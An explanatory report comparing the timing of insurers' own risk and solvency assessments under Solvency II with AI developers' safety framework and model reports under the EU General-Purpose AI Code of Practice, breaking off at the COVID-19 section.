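# Annual and event-triggered risk reporting by insurers and AI developers

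## Insurers' risk self-assessments and AI safety reports

Companies that report their risks to a public authority do so either at set intervals or after particular events. The European Union uses both kinds of timing for insurers and, since 2025, for developers of the most advanced AI models. An insurer examines its risks and finances in an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) and reports the result to its supervisor. An AI developer that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in writing how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models, and sends these documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

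An ORSA assesses whether the insurer will remain able to pay its policyholders, whereas the documents under the Code cover harm that a model could do to people outside the company. AI models' capabilities may also change greatly within months. How often a developer reports, and which events require it to report early, therefore determine how out of date the AI Office's information can become.

### What an ORSA contains

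Solvency II, the EU directive that has governed insurers' capital since 2016, requires an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) of every insurer it covers, including reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) reproduces this requirement, Article 45, in *Own risk and solvency assessment*. EIOPA issues guidelines on the ORSA, but insurers report the results to their own supervisory authority, such as BaFin in Germany.

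Article 45 requires the assessment to cover at least three elements. One is the insurer's overall solvency needs, which is the capital the insurer estimates it needs given its particular risks, approved limits on risk-taking and business strategy. The estimate must cover the long term as well as the short term, so an insurer that plans to sell cyber insurance should include the risks of that plan before it sells the first policy.

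The assessment also covers compliance with the legal capital rules. The most important of these is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital an insurer must hold under Solvency II, which should cover its losses in all but about one year in 200. The insurer has to assess whether it complies continuously, not just on the day it closes its books. It also has to assess its technical provisions, the money it sets aside for the claims it expects to pay. Insurers that use adjustments to soften the effect of market swings on their balance sheets carry out the capital check twice, with and without the adjustment.

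Finally, an insurer must assess in its ORSA how significantly its real risks deviate from the assumptions behind its SCR. It calculates the SCR with either a standard formula that EU law sets for the whole industry or an internal model that its supervisor has approved. If an insurer covers houses in a single river valley, a formula that assumes more widely spread policies may understate the cost of one flood, and the insurer must address that in its ORSA.

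An unfavourable ORSA does not by itself raise the SCR, because Article 45 prohibits using the assessment to calculate a capital requirement. A supervisor that wants the insurer to hold more capital needs a separate power, such as the capital add-on elsewhere in Solvency II. The ORSA is meant to influence the insurer's own decisions, since the insurer must continually take it into account in its strategy.

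Article 45 of the directive requires insurers to perform the assessment "regularly and without any delay following any significant change in their risk profile". A scheduled assessment, normally annual, is called a Regular ORSA, and one that follows a significant change is called a Non-regular ORSA. Insurers must report the results of each to the supervisor. The article sets no specific deadline for this, but the Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2015/35, give insurers two weeks from the end of the assessment.

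### The Code, the Framework and the Model Report

The law behind the AI documents is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into chatbots, AI agents and other products. The Code of Practice is a guide to complying with that part of the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The European Commission published the text on July 10, 2025.

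The transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The risk reports come from the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code", for short), which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

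Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that can give thousands of people working help with a biological weapon poses such a risk, but a chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice does not. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 51 of the Act as adopted in 2024 classifies models as posing systemic risk based partly on training computation, and presumes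 high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

The Code requires a developer to produce two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework ("Framework") covers the whole company and sets out how the developer assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, normally requires the Framework to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and to describe the safeguards each tier calls for. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, names who is responsible for each part of the work, and explains how it will update the Framework.

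The Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") applies this general method to a particular model and explains why that model's systemic risks are acceptable. For example, a Framework might require extra safeguards for any model that can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack. The Model Report would then describe how the developer tested a new model for that ability and what safeguards the developer has put in place. One Model Report can cover several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

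Much of the timing in the Code depends on when a model is "placed on the market" (released). Under the AI Act, this means making the model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A launch only in the United States does not count as a release.

The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, except those that national security law requires in a Model Report. The public may get a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

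The Code attaches stricter consequences to a bad result than the ORSA rules do. A signatory proceeds with developing, offering or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Article 45 does not require insurers to have a favourable ORSA before they offer a product.

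### What the Code binds developers to

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks whether or not they sign. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies may demonstrate compliance by other means.

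Under the Code's opening objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could send every document on time and still be in breach because the assessment behind them was poor. The Code's precise time limits do not appear in Article 55, so if a developer missed one, the AI Office would have to base any fine on the broader duties in the Act. Insurers are in a stricter position because the directive and the national law that implements it require them to perform an ORSA.

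In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. The total is not a reliable measure of how many companies write Model Reports, because many signatories are small firms and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models.

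The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and models released from that day on had to comply at once, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes the year in between as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into line.

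An amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, a few days before the AI Office gained these powers. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it postpones most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Press reports of a "delayed" AI Act refer to this postponement. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The one change that affects the Code is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in the Act, regularly evaluate whether they achieve their objectives, and publish its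 assessment of their adequacy.

On August 24, 2026, soon after gaining new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models carry systemic risk also received questions on Article 55. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. In Mätzler's experience, supervision had been "very cooperative" before the requests, which show that the AI Office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

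### Four ways to time a report

Under a fixed schedule, an insurer performs its ORSA every year, even if its business has hardly changed since the last one. Nobody has to notice a change for an assessment to be due, but the schedule takes no account of what happens between assessments.

A trigger is an event or finding that requires a new assessment or report before the next scheduled one. An insurer that takes over a competitor with very different risks, for example, may not be able to wait for next year's ORSA. Here somebody must notice the event and judge it serious enough, and in both systems that is in the first place the company itself. Rules often combine a trigger with a schedule. A developer reviews its Framework every 12 months or when it has reason to doubt it, whichever comes sooner, so that 12 months is the maximum interval: the longest time the rule allows between two reviews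 if no trigger occurs. (The Code also speaks of "trigger points" in a narrower sense. These are moments the developer chooses in advance for lighter tests of a model, e.g. after a certain amount of training.)

Some duties have no fixed date because they must be met before a particular action. A developer must complete a Model Report before releasing each model, so the number of reports due in a year depends on how many models it releases. The developer has a reason to finish the report because it cannot release the model otherwise, but this incentive ends once the model is released.

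A deadline for sending the result of an assessment applies only after the assessment is finished. A signatory must give the AI Office access to a new Framework within five business days of confirming it, which means obtaining the approvals that its internal rules require. This deadline does not limit how long the company takes to finish the document, so a report that arrives on time may still rely on tests that are months old.

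The table below sorts the duties in the two systems by these devices. A dash means the rules attach no such device to the duty.

| Duty | Fixed schedule | Trigger | Condition before an action | Deadline for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvency II** | | | | |
| Regular ORSA | Normally once a year | – | – | Two weeks after the assessment ends |
| Non-regular ORSA | – | Significant change in risk profile | – | Two weeks after the assessment ends |
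| **The Code** | | | | |
| First Framework | – | – | Confirmed at least two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model | Five business days after confirmation |
| Framework assessment | Every 12 months, counted from release | Reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or adherence to it, is materially undermined | – | Five business days after confirmation of any resulting Framework update |
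| Lighter model tests | At times the developer sets | At other points the developer sets, e.g. an amount of training | – | – |
| First Model Report | – | – | Complete before release | By release; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the developer's good faith and receives an interim report |
| Model Report update | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined | Complete before release of a deliberate model change that triggers the update | Five business days after confirmation; the same 15-day delay is possible |
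| Serious incident report | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | Serious incident involving the model | – | First report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution |

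## The regular annual ORSA

### Where the yearly rhythm comes from

The annual cycle of insurers' own risk and solvency assessments (ORSAs) began as guidance. Article 45(5) of Solvency II, which applies until late January 2027, uses the word "regularly" without specifying an interval. EIOPA set one in guidelines that took effect on January 1, 2016. Under Guideline 14 in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), an insurer should perform the ORSA at least once a year.

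The guidelines, which EIOPA addresses to national supervisors, have less force than the directive. A supervisor must make every effort to comply with them. If it decides not to, it must give EIOPA its reasons, and EIOPA then publishes that the supervisor does not comply.

Under Guideline 4, an insurer must state in a written policy how often it performs the ORSA and why that is often enough. The board (the "administrative, management or supervisory body" in the legal texts) approves the policy. The justification must take account of the insurer's risk profile and of how much its overall solvency needs fluctuate compared with its capital. For example, two insurers might each have €90 million of capital and estimate their needs at €60 million. If the first insurer's estimate rarely moves by more than €3 million in a year, an annual assessment leaves a wide margin. If the second invests heavily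 in shares and its estimate can rise by €40 million within months, its board would struggle to defend a yearly interval, because the surplus could disappear long before the next assessment.

EIOPA's explanatory text adds that the frequency of the ORSA should be proportionate. Because Guideline 14 requires at least one ORSA a year, proportionality could lead an insurer to perform more than one but never fewer. Respondents to EIOPA's 2014 consultation feared that the ORSA would overburden small and medium-sized insurers. EIOPA replied that every board must understand its company's risks and the capital they require. It accepted simpler methods for simpler companies but kept the annual minimum.

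### One cycle from start to finish

An annual ORSA starts from the insurer's balance sheet on a particular day, called the reference date. The insurer decides when to perform the assessment, but as a rule the reference date must be the same as for its SCR calculation, normally the last day of its financial year. The insurer can then compare its own view of its risks with an SCR that reflects the same assets and policies. EIOPA accepts a different date if the risk profile has not changed materially between the two dates.

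The board directs how staff carry out the assessment. Staff first identify all material risks, including those the SCR leaves out because they are hard to quantify, such as reputational damage. For each risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it through measures such as reinsurance, or do both.

The insurer then projects its capital and its capital requirements at least to the end of its business planning period, often three to five years. Suppose a home insurer has €150 million of capital and an SCR of €100 million on December 31, 2026. It plans to take on more customers, so it projects an SCR of €115 million and capital of €161 million for the end of 2029. Its capital would fall from 150% to 140% of the requirement, which is still comfortable. The insurer's actuaries must also report whether its technical provisions will continue to meet the legal rules and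 how uncertain the calculation is.

The insurer then tests the projection against bad events. In a stress test, the home insurer might assume a flood that costs it €40 million after reinsurance, which would leave €121 million, or 105% of the SCR. A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works back to its cause. Here, any loss above €46 million would push capital below the SCR. The insurer also identifies realistic responses to such a loss, for example cutting its dividend or raising new capital. Some respondents to the 2014 consultation objected that EU law did not prescribe stress tests for the ORSA. EIOPA answered that a company cannot plan for possible developments without analysing scenarios, including highly unfavourable ones.

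The board must challenge the results before it approves them. It questions which risks staff have included and whether the assumptions behind the SCR suit the company. At the home insurer, a director might ask why the plan assumes that reinsurers will sell flood cover at the old price in the year after a flood. EIOPA expects the insurer to record this challenge and to document the whole assessment in enough detail for a qualified outsider to evaluate it. The board also approves a capital plan, with alternatives in case conditions are much worse than expected.

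After the board approves the ORSA, the insurer communicates the conclusions to the relevant staff and reports to its supervisor. One report can serve both purposes if it is detailed enough. Article 312 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) gives the insurer two weeks from the end of the assessment to report to the supervisor, whereas it set the deadline for the annual figures at 14 weeks after the end of the financial year. If the board takes a month longer to approve the ORSA, the insurer can therefore report a month later and still meet the deadline.

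### How old the figures become

Suppose the home insurer's board approves the ORSA on June 15, 2027. If its approval concludes the assessment, and if the two-week limit of 2015 still applies, the report must reach the supervisor by June 29. By then, the balance sheet behind it is almost six months old. If the insurer keeps the same timetable, the next report arrives on June 29, 2028, and the supervisor has to rely on the 2027 report until then. Its figures are almost 18 months old by the time it is replaced, because of the six months of preparation plus the 12 months between reports.

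The supervisor receives other information in the meantime. Within five weeks of the end of each quarter, insurers submit quarterly templates, which are standard tables of figures on matters such as assets, technical provisions and capital. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) adds the five-week deadline to the Solvency II directive and allows 16 weeks for annual figures. The table shows what the home insurer's supervisor receives between the two ORSA reports.

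| Latest date of arrival | What the supervisor receives | Date of the new figures | Age of the figures in the 2027 ORSA report |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2027 | Quarterly templates | June 30, 2027 | 7 months |
| November 4, 2027 | Quarterly templates | September 30, 2027 | 10 months |
| February 4, 2028 | Quarterly templates | December 31, 2027 | 13 months |
| April 21, 2028 | Annual templates | December 31, 2027 | Almost 16 months |
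| May 5, 2028 | Quarterly templates | March 31, 2028 | 16 months |
| June 29, 2028 | Next ORSA report | December 31, 2027 | Almost 18 months |

The templates give the supervisor much more recent data than the ORSA, but they are a poor substitute for it. If a storm in October 2027 costs the home insurer €30 million, the supervisor can see the drop in capital by February 4, 2028. However, the templates don't include a new projection for the following years, stress tests on the weakened balance sheet or the board's plans. Unless the loss triggers a Non-regular ORSA, the supervisor may not receive this information until June.

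Insurers also write a regular supervisory report, a narrative about their business, governance, risks and capital. It is less frequent than the ORSA. Under the amended directive, most insurers submit one every three years, although a supervisor may ask for it more often.

Some supervisors will receive less data than the table suggests, because they may let insurers submit the quarterly figures only once a year if quarterly reporting would be too burdensome. The exempted insurers can together make up no more than 20% of the national market, and small insurers have priority. EIOPA has also cut the quarterly templates by 26% for individual insurers and by 36% for small and non-complex ones, according to Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, a September 2026 article in the Spanish insurance press.

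### Why a year suits insurers, and where it does not

An insurer's work already runs on an annual cycle. Each year it closes its accounts, usually revises its business plan, and calculates an SCR to cover one year of losses. Many property and liability policies run for 12 months, as do many reinsurance contracts, and a large share of these renew on January 1. A board that approves its ORSA in June has about six months to change prices or arrange more reinsurance before the renewals. A monthly ORSA would add little to these decisions, since the insurer generally cannot reprice a policy halfway through its term. It would help more with decisions the insurer can make on any day, such as selling shares or raising capital.

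A shared schedule also helps supervisors. Directive 2025/2 provides for them to ask certain insurers to consider risks to the wider financial system in their ORSAs. Supervisors then combine the results and tell insurers what to consider in future assessments. This would be very difficult if one insurer's figures were more than a year older than another's.

An annual assessment is poorly suited to risks that develop within weeks. A pandemic or a fall in share prices can make the projections out of date shortly after the board has approved them. The directive allows the Commission to extend reporting deadlines after health emergencies, natural catastrophes and other extreme events, because insurers may then be unable to report on time. As a result, supervisors may have to wait longer than usual for information while conditions are changing rapidly.

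Major business decisions can also come up between annual assessments. If the home insurer wants to take over a competitor in September, EIOPA expects it to consider the effect on its risks and capital through the ORSA before it decides. It can work out how the takeover would change the results of its last assessment instead of repeating the full assessment.

A year is a short time for other risks. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's directive give climate change as an example of a risk that the ORSA can capture better than the SCR, because it may take longer to materialise than the period the SCR is based on. Insurers with material exposure to climate risks will have to analyse long-term scenarios in the ORSA "within appropriate intervals", which need not mean every year. A scenario spanning decades is unlikely to change much in 12 months.

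### An annual duty in law from 2027

From January 30, 2027, the amended Article 45(5) will require insurers to perform the ORSA "annually, and without any delay following any significant change in their risk profile". Until then, the yearly interval depends on a guideline, and a national supervisor can depart from it by explaining its reasons to EIOPA, which the amendment will no longer allow. Most insurers already report every year, so the change will make little practical difference to them.

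The article does not define when the year starts. An insurer that finished one ORSA in February 2027 and the next in November 2028 would have performed one in each calendar year, with 21 months between them. A supervisor might well object, but the wording is looser than that of the AI Code, under which the 12 months for a developer's Framework assessment run from a model's release.

The amendment also requires the ORSA to include an analysis of the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in financial markets, including interest rates, inflation, pandemics and climate change. Insurers must also assess whether they could pay policyholders and other creditors on time under stressed conditions. An insurer with enough assets to cover its debts may still be unable to sell them quickly enough to pay this month's claims.

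The larger change in timing is that small and non-complex insurers may perform the ORSA "at least every two years" instead of every year. The same applies to certain captive insurers (companies that insure only their own group). A property or liability insurer qualifies as small and non-complex only if, among other conditions, it collects no more than €100 million in premiums a year, meets its SCR, and has premiums that on average exceeded its claims and expenses over three years. A life insurer qualifies only if its technical provisions do not exceed €1 billion. Insurers that use an internal model never qualify.

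An insurer that meets the criteria notifies its supervisor and declares that it plans no strategic change within three years that would stop it from meeting them. The insurer gains the status if the supervisor does not object within two months, or within four months for notifications made in the first six months of the new rules. Other insurers may apply for permission to use the longer interval, but they must declare that they plan no strategic change within three years that would affect their risk profile.

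The exception is therefore based on the expectation that these insurers' risks will stay stable. If the home insurer qualified and skipped the ORSA in 2028, its next report would arrive in June 2029, when the figures from December 31, 2026 would be almost 30 months old. If its supervisor had also excused it from quarterly reporting, the supervisor would receive new figures only once a year in the meantime.

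Directive 2025/2 contains several protections against this. A small insurer must still monitor its risks continuously and perform an ORSA without delay after a significant change. The supervisor can also order more frequent assessments if the insurer's circumstances call for them. An insurer that grows beyond the limits must tell the supervisor without delay, but it normally loses its status only after failing the criteria for two consecutive years. Until then, whether it must perform regular assessments more often depends largely on the supervisor.

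### EIOPA's plan to shorten the guidelines

While the annual rule was moving into the directive, EIOPA began to cut its own guidance. On April 15, 2026, *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (EIOPA, 2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA. The sets contain 294 guidelines, and EIOPA aims to make its Solvency II guidance at least 25% shorter where possible. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, the proposal would delete about 83 guidelines, or 28% of the total, including ORSA guidelines.

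EIOPA gave two reasons for deleting a guideline: the revised law already contains the rule, or insurers and supervisors already follow it routinely. Guideline 14 is an obvious candidate for deletion under the first reason, and insurers would lose nothing, because the amended Article 45 now contains the annual minimum. Guideline 4 is harder to replace because Article 45 does not require an insurer to explain in writing why its chosen frequency is adequate. That explanation is most useful when an annual assessment is too infrequent, but an insurer could omit it and still comply with the directive.

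The actuaries objected mainly to the second reason. *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe's response to EIOPA, argues that a practice may be well established precisely because a guideline exists. If EIOPA removes the guideline, the practice could fade as supervisors' staff change and newcomers no longer know why their predecessors insisted on it. The association applied this argument to guidelines on capital in particular and did not comment on those about the ORSA, but its warning would also fit Guideline 4, which insurers have followed for ten years.

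The industry also had reservations about shorter rules. Insurance Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the European insurance federation's response, points out that deleting a duplicate guideline saves a company no work if the duty remains in the law. Where EIOPA deletes an explanation, small insurers and new entrants may have to work out for themselves what their supervisor expects. Insurance Europe also asked EIOPA to keep the guidelines clear about how the ORSA should feed into strategic decisions.

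The consultation closed on July 8, 2026. A week later, EIOPA published eight sets of guidelines and technical standards for the revised Solvency II. XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) lists their subjects, which do not include the ORSA. Inese reported that by late September EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third. EIOPA had shortened nine sets before the April proposal, so the 25 probably include at least some of the 13 sets in that proposal. Neither announcement shows whether EIOPA kept Guidelines 4 and 14. The revised guidelines apply from January 30, 2027, as does the directive's annual duty, so insurers will have to perform an ORSA every year even if EIOPA deletes both guidelines.

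## When an insurer must repeat its ORSA early

In addition to its annual ORSA, an insurer must perform a Non-regular ORSA without any delay after a significant change in its risk profile, meaning the range and size of the risks it faces. Supervisors and insurers often call this an "ad hoc" ORSA. The duty to perform one has applied since 2016, and the amendment that takes effect in January 2027 leaves it unchanged.

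An insurer carries out a non-regular ORSA only if somebody notices a change and judges it significant. Insurers can prepare for that judgement by defining triggers in advance. Even so, during the COVID-19 pandemic supervisors and insurers disagreed about what the duty to repeat the ORSA early required.

### What counts as a significant change

Neither Article 45 nor EIOPA's guidelines set a percentage or an amount at which a change becomes significant. A single figure for all insurers would be hard to choose, since a loss of €10 million could ruin a small insurer but barely affect a large one.

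EIOPA's explanatory text to the guidelines instead gives examples of changes that may require an early ORSA. An insurer may start a new line of business, such as a home insurer selling cyber cover for the first time. It may transfer a portfolio of policies to another company, make major changes to its reinsurance, or sell government bonds to buy shares. It may also make major changes to its board-approved risk limits, or change its internal model. A model change may show that the last ORSA underestimated the insurer's risks, even though it does not alter the risks themselves.

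All of these examples are the insurer's own decisions, but external events can also change a risk profile. Elsewhere the text mentions changes in the economy, the law, taxation and the insurance market as external factors that could harm an insurer's solvency. EIOPA expects insurers to use their experience from stress tests and scenario analyses to judge whether an external event is significant.

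The home insurer from the previous section had €150 million of capital and an SCR of €100 million at the end of 2026. Its ORSA of June 2027 showed that a flood costing €40 million would leave it with 105% of its SCR at the end of 2029. Suppose a storm in October 2027 costs it €30 million. If nothing else changes, its projected capital for 2029 falls from €161 million to €131 million, or 114% of its projected SCR. The same flood would then leave it with only €91 million, or 79%. The insurer can work this out in an afternoon from its last ORSA. It still meets its SCR after the storm, but the flood would now take it below that level, so the board has good reason to treat the change as significant.

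The method depends on the quality of the earlier stress tests, because an insurer that has tested only a mild fall in share prices has little to compare a severe one with. In *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020), the German supervisor BaFin also expects insurers to use past stress tests to judge whether their risk profile has changed materially. But BaFin found in spot checks that many of these tests fell short. Insurers often tested one factor at a time, such as a fall in share prices, and rarely combined market losses with higher claims. Some tested only one degree of severity. Many tests had no material effect on the insurer's results, and many insurers did not evaluate the test results at all.

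Old data make the comparison even harder. In *ORSA Reports* (2017), the supervisor BaFin criticised insurers that performed their ORSA in the autumn with figures from the previous December. If share prices had fallen sharply in June, such an insurer might have needed a non-regular ORSA before finishing the regular one. BaFin considered limiting how old the data could be.

### How an insurer builds a trigger

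Under Guideline 4, an insurer's written ORSA policy must describe the circumstances that would require an ORSA outside the normal schedule. The insurer does not have to publish it. The Dutch Association of Insurers' *Vision on Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2012) describes in some detail how to choose triggers. Industry risk and capital specialists wrote this non-binding guide to good practice four years before Solvency II applied, using experience from a pilot by the Dutch supervisor.

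The insurer starts from the indicators it already monitors, such as its solvency ratio (its capital divided by its SCR) or the value of its investments. It ranks them and links them to its business plan and stress tests. Management then chooses perhaps five to ten that could justify a Non-regular ORSA and sets a threshold for each. The threshold should reflect the insurer's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the insurer repeats all or part of the ORSA, depending on how serious the breach is.

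Other triggers are events with no numerical threshold. The Dutch Association of Insurers gives as examples buying or selling a business and a significant change in regulation. The table below applies the guide's method to the home insurer, using invented thresholds.

| Trigger | Threshold | What the insurer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency ratio | Below 130%, or 20 percentage points lower than in the last ORSA | The full ORSA |
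| Loss from one storm or flood, after reinsurance | €20 million | Capital projections and flood stress tests |
| Value of investments | 10% lower than in the last ORSA | Capital projections and market stress tests |
| Reinsurance | Loss of flood cover, or a major change to it | Overall solvency needs and flood stress tests |
| New line of business | Any launch | Overall solvency needs and the check of the SCR's assumptions |
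| Takeover or portfolio transfer | Any that changes the SCR by more than 10% | The full ORSA |

The October storm would cross two of these thresholds because it costs more than €20 million and reduces the solvency ratio from 150% to about 120%.

The solvency ratio has two thresholds because each covers a case that the other misses. An insurer with a ratio of 250% could lose 60 percentage points and still be far above 130%, although something serious must have happened to it. An insurer that falls from 135% to 128% has lost only seven points, but it has much less room for another loss.

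A policy that relied on the solvency ratio alone would miss other problems, because the SCR leaves out some risks that are hard to quantify and the ratio does not show whether the insurer has enough cash to pay this month's claims. Under a related duty, insurers must notify their supervisor when their financial position deteriorates. BaFin has criticised some companies for checking only whether their SCR ratio had fallen, although the German law also refers to risks to an insurer's ability to pay and to meet its obligations.

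Thresholds also involve a trade-off between missed and unnecessary assessments. If the home insurer repeated its ORSA whenever its ratio moved by two points, an ordinary month on the stock market could trigger a repeat. The Dutch Association of Insurers warns that even a partial ORSA takes a lot of time and resources. But with a threshold of 50 points, the insurer's capital would fall to its SCR before the trigger applied.

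The guide treats a trigger as a reason to consider an ORSA, so management still has to decide whether to perform one. Managers who have just moved the company's money into shares, for example, may prefer to see a fall in share prices as temporary. A threshold that the board approved in advance makes this harder, because management then has to explain why it is not acting. The Dutch Association of Insurers also recommends a quarterly risk report of no more than ten pages that compares the insurer's current risks with its risk appetite. With such a report, the board would not have to rely on management to tell it about a breach.

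EIOPA may have dropped Guideline 4, which requires insurers to define their triggers in advance, from the shortened guidelines that apply from January 30, 2027. Even without it, insurers would have to reassess after a significant change.

### Major decisions before the insurer takes them

Insurers carry out a non-regular ORSA after a change has happened. Under paragraph 2.60 of EIOPA's explanatory text, they must also make a check before a takeover or any other major decision that may materially affect their risks or capital. The board has to ask whether the effects are desirable, affordable and feasible given the company's capital.

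The insurer can usually answer this by adjusting its last ORSA. Suppose the home insurer wants to take over a motor insurer. The price is €5 million more than the net value of what it would acquire, so its capital would fall from €150 million to €145 million. The combined business would have an SCR of €120 million, so the solvency ratio would fall from 150% to 121%, below the insurer's own threshold of 130%. To meet that threshold, the insurer would have to raise another €11 million. The board can then decide whether the takeover is still worth it, or negotiate a lower price.

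If the insurer goes ahead, the takeover may be a significant change that requires a Non-regular ORSA. The earlier calculation covers part of that assessment, but it is based on estimates. After the takeover, the insurer can examine the motor policies in detail and may find that the other company set aside too little money for injury claims.

Supervisors have had difficulty checking whether insurers follow this rule. In 2017 BaFin found that ORSA reports, particularly those from insurance groups, contained little information about which strategic decisions insurers had examined in advance and with what results. Many reports only stated that the company had complied. BaFin asked for more detail, because a supervisor cannot tell from such a statement whether the board considered the ORSA before a takeover or only after signing the contract.

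### How long a triggered assessment may take

The law requires an insurer to act without any delay, and EIOPA's explanatory text says "immediately". Neither gives a number of days or weeks for completing the assessment. The two-week period for reporting to the supervisor starts only when the assessment ends.

Suppose the storm hits the home insurer on October 10, 2027. The insurer finishes estimating its losses at the end of the month, and management then decides to repeat the ORSA. Staff prepare new projections and stress tests, which the board approves on January 25, 2028. The insurer has until February 8 to report to its supervisor, which by then already has the quarterly figures for December, due on February 4. The supervisor could argue that the insurer should have finished sooner, but the insurer would not have missed any deadline.

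The directive is more precise once an insurer's capital falls below the SCR. Article 138 requires the insurer to tell its supervisor immediately and submit a recovery plan within two months. The insurer must also tell the supervisor if its capital is at risk of falling below the SCR in the next three months. A non-regular ORSA should normally begin long before capital gets this low, while the insurer still has a choice of remedies.

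According to EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), an insurer that decides on a Non-regular ORSA should consider whether it needs to repeat the whole assessment or only the areas that have changed. A partial assessment can save time. After the storm, for instance, the home insurer could update its flood tests and capital projections and leave its analysis of cyberattacks as it was. But a partial assessment may miss a connection between risks. If the insurer examined only the flood risk, it would overlook that it may have to sell shares at a bad time to pay thousands of claims at once.

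The board may also have less influence on a hurried assessment. In its response to the draft of that statement, *Consultation paper on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA* (2021), the Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that a non-regular ORSA is a reaction to events, so a board may be unable to direct it in the same way as a scheduled one. The association asked for more flexibility, but EIOPA's final statement does not relax the board's role.

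An insurer may also find partway through an early ORSA that its risk profile has not changed materially. In Germany it may then stop the assessment, but BaFin (2020) expects it to promptly submit its results so far, along with its assumptions and methods. This gives the supervisor a chance to disagree. It also creates a little extra work for the insurer, which could discourage it from starting an assessment when it is unsure whether one is needed.

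### Few early assessments before the pandemic

German insurers seem to have carried out few non-regular ORSAs at first. In October 2017, less than two years after Solvency II took effect, BaFin said it had received "only a relatively small number" of such reports, but it did not publish a figure.

Some insurers may have had no significant change in so short a period, and others may have included a change in their next regular ORSA. Others may have missed a trigger or not reported the results. BaFin probably did not regard the low number of reports as a sign of stability, because it listed the submission of ad hoc reports among the weak spots in insurers' practice. It also reminded insurers that they must report the results of a Non-regular ORSA even if the assessment does not confirm the change they suspected. This suggests that BaFin thought some assessments had gone unreported, though it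 did not say so.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic was a much harder test because it affected many of an insurer's risks at once. Share prices fell sharply in March 2020. Event organisers and travellers claimed for cancellations, while restaurants and shops argued over whether their policies covered forced closures. Life and health insurers had to allow for more deaths and illness.

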